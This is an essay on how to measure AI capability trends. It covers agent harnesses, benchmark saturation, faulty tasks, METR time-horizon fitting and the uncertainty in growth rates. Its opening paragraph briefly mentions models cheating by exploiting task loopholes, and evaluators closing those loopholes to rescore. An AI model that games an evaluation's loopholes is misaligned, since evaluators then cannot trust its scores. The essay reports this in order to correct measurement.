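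To narrow the range, an evaluator can close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. If the model then solves 4 of the 10 tasks, its rate is 35%. The evaluator should also rerun older models on the repaired tasks, since the repair may have made those tasks harder. Changing the instructions is another option, but it changes the protocol. METR thinks prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

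METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way to assess one model when its horizon is so uncertain. But an analyst can't use that judgement as evidence that the trend continued, because it partly relies on the trend. It is better to plot all three horizons, or fit the trend under each scoring rule. Most of the older points will hardly move, so the range of fitted slopes will show how much the conclusion depends on how recent models are scored.

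### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and goals without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains it, runs models with two kinds of agent software, called harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises long conversations to fit within the model's limits.

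ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The results also depend on how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
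| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort, so an analyst needs to know the effort setting to convert scores from one harness to the other. More reasoning also doesn't always help with the Standard harness, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in the previous generation. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game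 again before every move, with only a partial record of its actions and some brief notes.

People then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's earlier score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain of 3.0 logits is still very large, but much smaller than the 9.4 logits implied by the comparison people repeated. The exact value of 9.4 means little because a small error near 100% changes the logit a great deal.

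Specialised software doesn't always help this much. METR (2026) compared its general agent software with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of resampled data sets, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

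METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex may be less suited to its tasks because people usually check in on their work, whereas METR's tests run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. METR also warns that its versions of the two products were still rough, so the result does not rule out that better agent software could raise either horizon.

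### A fixed protocol or the best one for each model

With a fixed protocol, every model gets the same agent software, token budget and scoring rules, so the trend shows how much the models have improved under those conditions. With the best protocol for each model, the trend shows what people can achieve with AI at a given time, which includes improvements in the software around the models. An invented example, in logits, shows how far the two can differ:

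| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New model | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The new model leads by 1.0 logit on the old software and by 2.2 on the new software. If each model uses the best software of its own time, growth is 2.5. All three are correct answers to different questions. A forecaster predicting what AI systems will be able to do next year probably needs the 2.5 figure, while a researcher studying progress in the models themselves needs one of the other two.

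A fixed protocol can favor some models over others. A harness that discards private reasoning between moves doesn't affect a model that does no such reasoning, but it can severely limit one trained to rely on it. This would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products, because those best match real use. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a consistent comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. I think each approach suits the question it is meant to answer, and ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

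The best-protocol series has a different weakness, which is that its scores depend on how hard evaluators looked for good settings. If four settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average. If evaluators tried one setting for old models and four for new ones, this bias would look like progress. The ECI is exposed to it because Epoch AI uses each model's highest score. METR reduces it by choosing the agent software on a small set of development tasks and measuring the horizon on a separate, larger set.

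A limit on tokens or other resources that older models never reached may stop newer ones before they finish, so this budget, which has its own term in Costa's equation, needs particular care in a long series. METR checks for this problem by plotting the success rate against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the budget may be too small. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the evaluation with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

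An evaluator who publishes both series can treat them as follows:

| | Fixed-protocol series | Best-protocol series |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Freeze the prompts, agent software, budget, number of attempts and grader | Choose settings on development tasks, with similar effort for every model |
| When better software appears | Keep the old version running | Add it, and rerun older models where possible |
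| When a change is unavoidable | Run old and new models under both versions, then start a new segment | Record the date and the new settings |
| Main risk | The protocol may hold newer models back | The search for good settings may favour newer models |

Each point should be labeled with its protocol version, and the fixed-protocol and best-protocol series should never share a trend line. If the best-protocol scores rise steadily faster, a growing share of users' gains comes from software and settings that the fixed protocol leaves out, including features such as compaction, which developers may have trained the newer models to use.

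Sometimes older models cannot be run under the same protocol as newer ones. For example, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 cannot be run with METR's current software. A series that uses a fixed protocol then has to begin with the first generation that can run it.

### Uneven skills

Even under one protocol, a model may do better on some kinds of tasks than its general capability predicts. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' actual scores with the scores predicted from a single capability number. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks, which combine text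 with images or other media.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same question with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. All its listed weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on the others.

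The second component had positive weights for computer-use and other agentic tasks, and negative weights for visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claudes, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data, and later components looked like noise.

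The analysis required a complete table, so Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are, because a filled-in score can't reveal an unusual strength or weakness. Models may therefore be more specialised than the small second component suggests.

A strong first component also doesn't prove a single underlying ability. Scores in coding, mathematics and vision would still rise together over time if developers improved each through separate work. Epoch AI points out that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. An analyst who wants to know whether two skills are related apart from this shared trend should compare models from the same period or remove the time trend from both scores.

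### How the mix of benchmarks changes the trend

A general index is roughly a weighted average of skills, and its weights depend on which benchmarks are available. Suppose that coding and mathematics each improve by 1 logit per generation, and that developers then shift their effort towards coding. Coding now improves by 1.5 logits per generation and mathematics by 0.5. An index with equal weights still rises by 1 logit per generation. But if evaluators also introduce many new coding benchmarks, so that coding makes up 80% of the index, growth becomes

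0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3

The index shows a 30% acceleration, although the average of the two skills is improving at the same rate as before. If mathematics made up 80% of the mix, the index would show a slowdown to 0.7. Linking the old and new sets of benchmarks through bridge models removes any jump in the index where the mix changes, but the slope still changes afterward.

This could easily happen in practice. The older benchmarks in the ECI include many tests of language and knowledge, such as HellaSwag, LAMBADA and TriviaQA. Newer ones more often involve long software or computer-use tasks, such as OSWorld 2.0, DeepSWE and PostTrainBench. Specialisation also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software engineering than their general ECI predicts. Their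 weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, as the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores.

Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. It would like to include more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can't show which domain is improving faster. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on these scales too, so both indices rise by 20 points between those models even if coding improved twice as fast as mathematics. The indices can show that a family of models is relatively strong in a domain, or that a model has made a sudden jump there. To compare growth rates, an analyst needs a unit from outside the index, such as the time a human needs to complete a task.

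### One scale or several

Instead of one capability per model, an analyst can estimate several:

score = σ(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 + … − d)

Each θ is one of the model's skills, and each loading a measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that skill. A Bayesian version of the ECI with four skill axes separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. A model can be ahead on one axis and behind on another, which a single number can't represent.

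Modeling several skills requires many more parameters. With four skills per model and four loadings per benchmark, the table that Ho and colleagues used would have only about 1.5 scores per parameter instead of five. The scores also don't uniquely determine the skills. For example, replacing two skills with their sum and difference, and adjusting the loadings to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Requiring positive loadings rules out some of these alternatives but not all.

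The four-axis model relies on additional assumptions because repeated runs without them produced different sets of axes. One is a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the one before it. This is plausible, but it builds part of the trend into the analysis before the analyst has measured it. The expectation matters most where data are missing. No frontier model has taken the tests that define the question-answering axis, so new models' positions on it come mainly from the assumptions. Each axis needs its own bridge models, just as a single scale does.

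Using several scales is worthwhile despite this drawback when a decision depends on one domain. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks needs a cybersecurity trend, because a general index could hide a sharp rise in that skill. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Separate scales are also worth trying when residuals in one domain keep growing with release date, as long as each domain has enough benchmarks and the statistical model with separate scales predicts held-out scores better.

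For a long general trend, I would usually keep one scale, because it uses the sparse data more efficiently and gives an analyst less freedom to choose the axis with the most striking growth. But each domain's weight should stay fixed from year to year. An analyst can do this by grouping the benchmarks by subject and giving each group a constant share of the total weight. Refitting the trend with each group left out in turn then shows how much the trend depends on that group. If the growth rate falls by a third without the coding benchmarks, the analyst should not describe the original rate as the rate of general progress.

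## Measuring models that solve nearly every task

The newest point on a capability trend is often the least certain. The newest model is usually the strongest, so it fails the fewest tasks, and only its failures show how close it is to the top of the test. For a model that solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of the logit is

1/√(np(1−p))

On a test of 200 tasks this gives:

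| Tasks solved | Logit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.71 |

A test would need about 2,550 tasks to measure a model at 98% as precisely as 200 tasks measure one at 50%.

The uncertainty is also lopsided. A model that fails four of the 200 tasks scores 98%, or 3.9 logits, and the exact 95% interval for its capability runs from 2.9 to 5.2 logits. If the previous model stood at 2.9 logits and progress is normally 1 logit per generation, as in the six-model example, the new model's gain could be anywhere from zero to 2.3 logits, more than twice the usual amount.

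METR's intervals widened in the same way. According to METR, they used to extend by a factor of about 2 in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the old task suite, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was more than four times the estimate. An index that combines many benchmarks is less affected, as long as some of them are still hard for the newest models.

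### Faulty tasks and the score ceiling

If some tasks have a wrong answer key or a broken test, even a perfect model can't reach 100%. An analyst can allow for this by adding a ceiling c, the share of tasks that a model can get right, to the score curve:

score = c × σ(θ − b)

Suppose 3% of the tasks are faulty, so the ceiling c is 0.97. A model that scores 95% has then solved 0.95/0.97 = 97.9% of the valid tasks, which raises its logit from 2.94 to 3.86. For a weaker model that scores 50%, the correction gives 51.5%, a change of only 0.06 logits. A series of models that went from 50% to 95% therefore gained 3.80 logits, but without the correction it appears to have gained 2.94. Most of the missing gain is at the end of the series, so progress appears to slow there.

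The corrected estimate depends heavily on the exact number of faulty tasks. A model that scores 95% on a 200-task test fails ten tasks. If six of those are faulty, four failures are real and the logit is 3.86. With four faulty tasks the logit would be 3.46, and with eight it would be 4.55. With ten, the model would have solved every valid task and its logit would be infinite. Miscounting by two tasks therefore moves the estimate about as much as sampling error does. High reliability is even harder to measure. METR points out that if faulty tasks capped scores at 98%, its method would put every model's 99% time horizon at zero.

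Estimating the ceiling from the scores of a few strong models is risky, because a test with faulty tasks and a test with some very hard ones produce similar scores. Results on individual tasks are more informative. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models agree less often with the answer key. They fitted each question's curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and again with it fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the zero ceiling explained the answers better. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled, but it based this on the answers of several strong models, so the figure is not a comparison with human experts.

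Land and Bikel note that a low ceiling can also mean that a question is ambiguous, or too hard for the best models. Their method is therefore better for choosing which tasks people should review than for deleting tasks automatically. Deleting tasks because the strongest models failed them would raise those models' scores whether or not the tasks were faulty.

### What two audits found

A far larger share of FrontierMath's problems were faulty than the 3% in the example. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

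Tier 4, the research-level part, originally had 50 problems. Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed seven, so the ceiling on the old version was about 62%. The agency Digital Applied, in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), put GPT-5.5 at roughly 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. Dividing 35% by the ceiling gives only 56%. The repaired problems may have been easier than the rest, or the two runs may have used different settings, and with so few problems some of the difference between 56% and 72.5% could be chance. If these second-hand figures are right, the ceiling correction would have accounted for a little over half of the change in logits.

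Tier 4 is also small. Two of its 43 remaining problems are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the other 41. A model that solves 40 of them scores 97.6%, with a standard error of about 1 logit. This random error remains even after repairing the problems removes a systematic one.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, also contained faulty tasks, a problem that a ceiling can't correct. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests required a function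 with a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution could fail.

If those 82 tasks were impossible and the other 418 sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then be a gain of 1.25 logits instead of 0.35, which would indicate rapid progress rather than a plateau. But the ceiling formula assumes that no model solves a faulty task, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed prior knowledge, from the project's release notes, of a parameter the tests required. For some tasks, OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or details of the task text.

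Contamination changes the estimate a great deal. If an analyst corrects only for the ceiling, a score of 80.9% means the model solved 96.8% of the valid tasks, or 3.4 logits. If the same model had solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks from memory, it would have solved only about 374 of the 418 valid ones, which is 89%, or 2.1 logits. An analyst with task-level results can avoid this by leaving the faulty tasks out of the score. Memorised solutions to valid tasks would still inflate the score, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved.

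OpenAI's February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement is out of date. A later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

### Rejoining a repaired test to its old scores

Scores from before and after a repair don't belong in one series. With Digital Applied's figures, GPT-5.5 alone would appear to gain 1.6 logits from one version of Tier 4 to the next. The safest solution is to recalculate every old model's score on the repaired test. How much work this takes depends on what the maintainers did to each task:

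| Change to the task | Treatment of an old model's result |
|---|---|
| None | Keep it |
| New answer key, same question | Regrade the stored answer |
| New question, instructions or tests | Run the model again |
| Removed | Delete it for every model |

Regrading takes little effort, but it requires the model's answers. A record that the model failed is not enough, because the new key may accept the answer it gave.

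Epoch AI reran some models after correcting FrontierMath. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch says that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, and that it had added corrected scores for a selection of notable older models. Researchers can use these models' old and corrected scores to estimate corrected scores for the rest, if the rerun models cover a wide enough range of old scores.

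Models that are no longer available can still be compared directly with newer ones on the about 203 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems that did not change. If only a model's old overall score survives, the last resort is to divide it by the ceiling. The analyst should then give a range by repeating the calculation with the ceiling a few percentage points higher and lower, and check the method on models that have scores on both versions.

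### How METR's longest horizons depend on the curve

A time horizon near the end of METR's suite also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For each model, METR fits

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's tasks end at 30 hours, so there are few tasks on which a strong model usually fails. This leaves the steepness of its curve poorly determined, and both the 50% and the 80% horizon depend on it. The two are related by

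50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is 4 times the 80% horizon if the slope parameter β is 1, and 5.7 times if β is 0.8. A fitted curve that is too flat usually makes the estimate of a strong model's 50% horizon too long and the estimate of its 80% horizon too short.

In March 2026, METR corrected a regularisation mistake in its time horizon estimates. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The fitting procedure had subtracted a penalty equal to β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth.

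Failures on very short tasks have a similar effect. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a task that takes a person one minute. Real models occasionally do, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. To measure the effect, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. Better results on easy tasks should not make a model look less able to do long ones, so at least part of the 12-hour estimate comes from the choice of curve.

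METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates, including a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, curves that fall more gradually, and methods that assume no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Adding the ceiling lowered the 50% horizon only slightly, to about 11 hours. Using one slope for all models lowered it to a little over 8 hours.

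The shared slope predicted best when METR held out whole families of similar tasks and tested each method on them. Estimating a separate slope for every model seems to add more noise than information. Using the shared slope lowers the newest model's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8, or about half a doubling, and the choice generally matters less for earlier models. Most of the alternatives also lowered recent horizons, so the published 12 hours is near the top of the range.

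All the reasonable curves gave estimates within METR's published interval, and METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Some of the disagreement between curves may come from noise in the task lengths, since four curves gave 6.8 to 7.9 hours after METR roughly corrected for that noise. An analyst should still fit several curves to every model on the trend and report how much the growth rate changes. Changing the curve for only the newest model would create another break in the series.

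### Estimating capability from correct solutions

Two models that solve the same tasks may solve them differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tests whether these differences can keep an old benchmark useful. Its evidence comes from transcripts of the models' reasoning, messages and tool use.

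The researchers recreated saturation with past models, which they grouped into half-year periods. Models from one period served as references for predicting those in the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They measured each model's capability by fitting an item-response model to the remaining, harder tasks. The prediction methods were given only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated tasks, so they could not use the score itself.

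The best method was pairwise judging:

1. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and chooses the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders.
2. Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities are known, show how the judge's choices relate to differences in capability. The relation is log-odds of winning = k × difference in capability, with a separate k for each benchmark.
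3. Comparisons between a new model and the references place the new model on the scale. The final estimate is a weighted average that also includes the references' mean capability.

For example, suppose a new model wins 75 of 100 comparisons with a reference model whose capability is 1.0. With one win added to each side to avoid infinite values, the log-odds are ln(76/26) = 1.07. If k is 1.5, the new model's capability is 1.07/1.5 = 0.7 units higher, or 1.7.

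For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, 1.01 for scoring one transcript at a time, and 0.86 for simple features such as length and word choice. The 5.3-fold reduction from the baseline means that a typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5.

However, the baseline is easy to beat. It gives every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which assumes no progress. In coding in early 2026, the new models averaged about 1.0 unit above the reference models on the study's overall capability scale, but differed from one another by only about 0.3. Roughly nine-tenths of the baseline's squared error on that scale would therefore come from ignoring progress. Extending the old trend might also have beaten the baseline by a wide margin. But that forecast couldn't be used to measure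 the trend, so the independent evidence of progress in transcripts is still valuable.

The results were much less consistent over a longer period. The researchers repeated the test in science and mathematics for five half-years, from early 2024 to early 2026. In four of these ten cases, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline:

| Subject and period | Baseline error | Pairwise error |
|---|---|---|
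| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Mathematics, early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The failure in early 2025 is the most serious for measuring a trend, because a trend based on these estimates would have missed most of a real jump in mathematical capability. That period's models included the first reasoning models in the study, and pairwise judging underestimated the mathematical capability of all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for them and 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, but the change was not statistically significant.

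The definition of saturation also makes pairwise judging look better, because it includes tasks that the top three reference models solved but weaker models could still fail. When *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts only tasks that every reference and new model solved, the method's error rises from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. In science it is 118% of the baseline's, though the interval is wide. The error is lower in coding (19%) and cybersecurity (40%), where solutions involve many steps, so two successful attempts can differ more.

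The judge may also reward a style of writing instead of capability. In a worked physics example, it picked the solution with the longer derivation and missed a mistake in it. If developers train models to write shorter or longer solutions, the value of k that fit the old models may be wrong for the new ones. More comparisons would not correct this, and in at least one case the error grew as the researchers added tasks.

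Pairwise judging costs only $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, so it is worth trying for coding and cybersecurity. It can't keep a benchmark useful indefinitely, because the reference models' capabilities must be measured on harder tasks and the reference models go out of date quickly. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

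### A lower bound, harder tasks or a delay

When a model scores near a benchmark's ceiling, the analyst should first remove faulty tasks and refit the scores with several reasonable curves. If the resulting estimates vary by less than the progress expected between generations, an ordinary estimate with an interval is good enough. If they vary by more, the choice of method depends on what the test can still measure and how soon someone needs the answer.

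A lower bound is the best choice when the test clearly separates the new model from older ones but can't show how far ahead it is. If a model solves all 200 valid tasks, its success rate on similar tasks is above 98.5% with 95% confidence, which puts its capability at 4.2 logits or more. The trend estimate should treat this value as a bound, which a regression for censored data does by using the probability that capability exceeds 4.2. Treating 4.2 as an exact measurement or leaving out the model would bias the trend towards a slowdown.

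Evaluators need harder tasks once several models have reached a benchmark's upper limit, or when a decision depends on the differences between those models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes a harder set, FrontierMath Erdős, which contains 68 open problems and was released in September 2026. If older models solve none of these problems, evaluators also need tasks of intermediate difficulty to link the set to the old scale.

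Waiting to publish an estimate makes sense if a repaired or harder test is due soon and nobody needs the estimate before then. METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it is confident in. After its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one, though it also skips some models because its capacity is limited. If the missing models are the strongest, a trend line fitted to the others will make progress look slower than it is. The analyst should therefore set a date in advance and publish a lower bound if the better test has not arrived by then.

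## Calculating the growth rate and its uncertainty

Two analysts with the same linked series can publish different growth rates or uncertainty intervals, because they include different models or leave out different sources of error.

### Which models to count

Most published trends use only record models, those that scored higher than every earlier release. This suits questions about the best AI available at a given time, but it favours models whose scores are too high by chance, because they are more likely to set records.

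Suppose several models have the same capability, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The best of two scores exceeds the true capability by 0.17 logits on average, and the best of ten by 0.46. If evaluators used the best score from two models at the start of a series and from ten models at the end, five steps later, the excess would grow by 0.29 logits and add about 0.06 logits per step to the slope. If they tested the same number of models at every step, the excess would be constant and would not affect the slope.

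The bias is smaller when the models differ in capability, because the best model then gets the highest score more often. If true capabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score is too high by 0.12 with two models and 0.33 with ten.

More models now score close to the record. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, no other model released in 2023 came within four ECI points of GPT-4. Three models released in the seven weeks after Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 came within four points of it. Fable 5 leads the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 points, but its 90% interval extends about three points either way, so it may hold the record by chance.

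An analyst with task-level results can avoid most of this bias by splitting the tasks in half, choosing the record models on one half and measuring them on the other. Without such results, the analyst can check whether the rate changes under a different selection rule. Epoch AI tried four in its April 2026 study of acceleration and reached the same broad conclusions with each:

| Rule | What enters the fit | Weakness |
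|---|---|---|
| Record models | Each model that beat all earlier releases | Favours lucky scores and gives more weight to periods with many records |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Misses records by other developers |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, on every day | Repeats each record many times, so ordinary standard errors are too small |
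| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, read every day | Has the same problem, and assumes steady progress between releases |

Daily interpolation prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress, while the daily maximum has the advantage of including the time since the last record. In the September data, Fable 5 was still the best model in mid-August with 162.5 points, while the trend line had risen to 164.5. A fit to the record models alone ignores the two months since Fable 5 set the record. Including that time makes little difference here, since carrying each record forward to 1 September gives a slope of 14.5 points a year, compared with 14.2 from the record models alone.

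Evaluators also choose which models to include before any analyst sees the data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's time horizons, METR adds a model mainly when it expects the model to advance the frontier. Analysts can use such a sample to estimate the trend in the best models, but not in the average model.

### Carrying the link's error into the rate

Costa's link between the two METR suites has a slope of 1.206. Dividing METR's old doubling time of 165 days by this slope gives a converted doubling time of 137 days. The slope's interval, 1.021 to 1.390, gives a range of 119 to 162 days. Horizons grow 6.4-fold per year, with a range of 4.8-fold to 8.4-fold.

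This range treats the 165 days as exact, but METR's own interval for it runs from 129 to 211 days. On a natural-log scale, the link's interval extends about 0.154 either way and the old trend's about 0.246. If the two errors were independent, the combined half-width would be

√(0.154² + 0.246²) = 0.29

Dividing and multiplying 137 days by e^0.29 = 1.34 gives an interval of about 102 to 183 days, nearly twice as wide as the interval from the link alone.

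The two errors are probably correlated, because both calculations use the old horizons. If chance spread the old horizons too far apart, the old growth rate would be too high and the link's slope too low, so the errors would partly cancel when the rate and slope are multiplied. With a correlation of −0.5, the interval would shrink to about 110 to 170 days. Nobody has published this correlation, so an analyst has to recalculate both the trend and the link from the same resampled data.

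### A bootstrap for the whole calculation

When an analyst bootstraps a linked trend, each repetition on resampled data has to include every step that depends on the data:

1. Draw groups of similar tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all the models' results on each task together. A task that belongs to both benchmark versions enters both.
2. Draw models at random, with replacement.
3. Recalculate every score, and refit the link using the bridge models in that draw.
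4. Convert the scores, select the record models again, and fit the trend.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the slopes is the interval.

The random draw of tasks often affects the growth rate's uncertainty more than the draw of models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. A success rate of 50% on 14 independent tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so they were probably not independent, which is why the first step draws groups of similar tasks.

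Resampling models can be unreliable when there are few bridge models. Seven random draws with replacement from METR's seven bridge models leave out both versions of GPT-4 about 9% of the time. The link is then fitted only to models from 2025, whose horizons are too close together to determine its slope. Drawing old and new bridge models separately prevents this, but the interval will still be too narrow if GPT-4 is unusual, because there are no other weak bridge models.

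The fourth step also roughly measures the bias from selecting records. Resampling adds new random error to scores that already contain some, so the resampled records are too high for the same reason as the original ones. If the average resampled slope is 0.03 above the original slope, the original is probably too steep by a similar amount.

Epoch AI follows much of this procedure for the ECI. It refits the frontier trend in each of 500 bootstrap samples of the index and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the slopes. A forecast needs a wider interval than the slope does because individual models also scatter around the line, so Epoch AI adds that scatter when it predicts the next record model. For 1 January 2027, the trend line is at 170 points, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

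A bootstrap accounts only for errors that vary between resamples. If newer models have an unfair advantage on every task, they will have it in every resample, so the bootstrap won't account for it. To examine the effects of benchmark drift, protocol changes and the choice of scale, an analyst has to refit the trend under different assumptions.

### Two published rates

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has grown by 0.55 units a year since 2023. They also repeated the analysis with different data:

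| Data | Units a year | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, from 2023 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 100 random selections of benchmarks | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Including results from before 2023 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The starting date affects the growth rate much more here than the choice of benchmarks does. Adding the older results lowers the rate by almost a quarter, which puts it outside the main analysis's interval. That interval covers the uncertainty in fitting a line to the data from 2023 onwards, but it does not account for uncertainty about whether 2023 is the right place to start. Ho and colleagues prefer the later start because older results are sparse.

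They also found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score than on benchmarks for which none had, a difference of about 11 weeks of progress at the main rate. The difference was not statistically significant. It would change the growth rate only if it grew over time, which this comparison of averages doesn't test.

The ECI's current rate is 14 points a year, based on record models released since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI has published several estimates, each for a different period:

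| Estimate | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, December 2025 | – | 15.5 since the start of 2024 (90% interval 13 to 18) |
| Epoch AI's analysis with a break in April 2024 | About 8 | About 15 |
| Epoch AI, data from 1 September 2026 | 6, non-reasoning models | 14, reasoning models |

The fall from 15.5 to 14 is not evidence of a slowdown, because 14 is well within the interval of the first estimate and the two estimates come from different periods and different editions of the index.

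A Globaia page lists a later frontier score of 174. It lists GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data, so it probably uses a newer edition in which old scores have changed. An analyst updating the rate should therefore recalculate the slope from the complete new edition.

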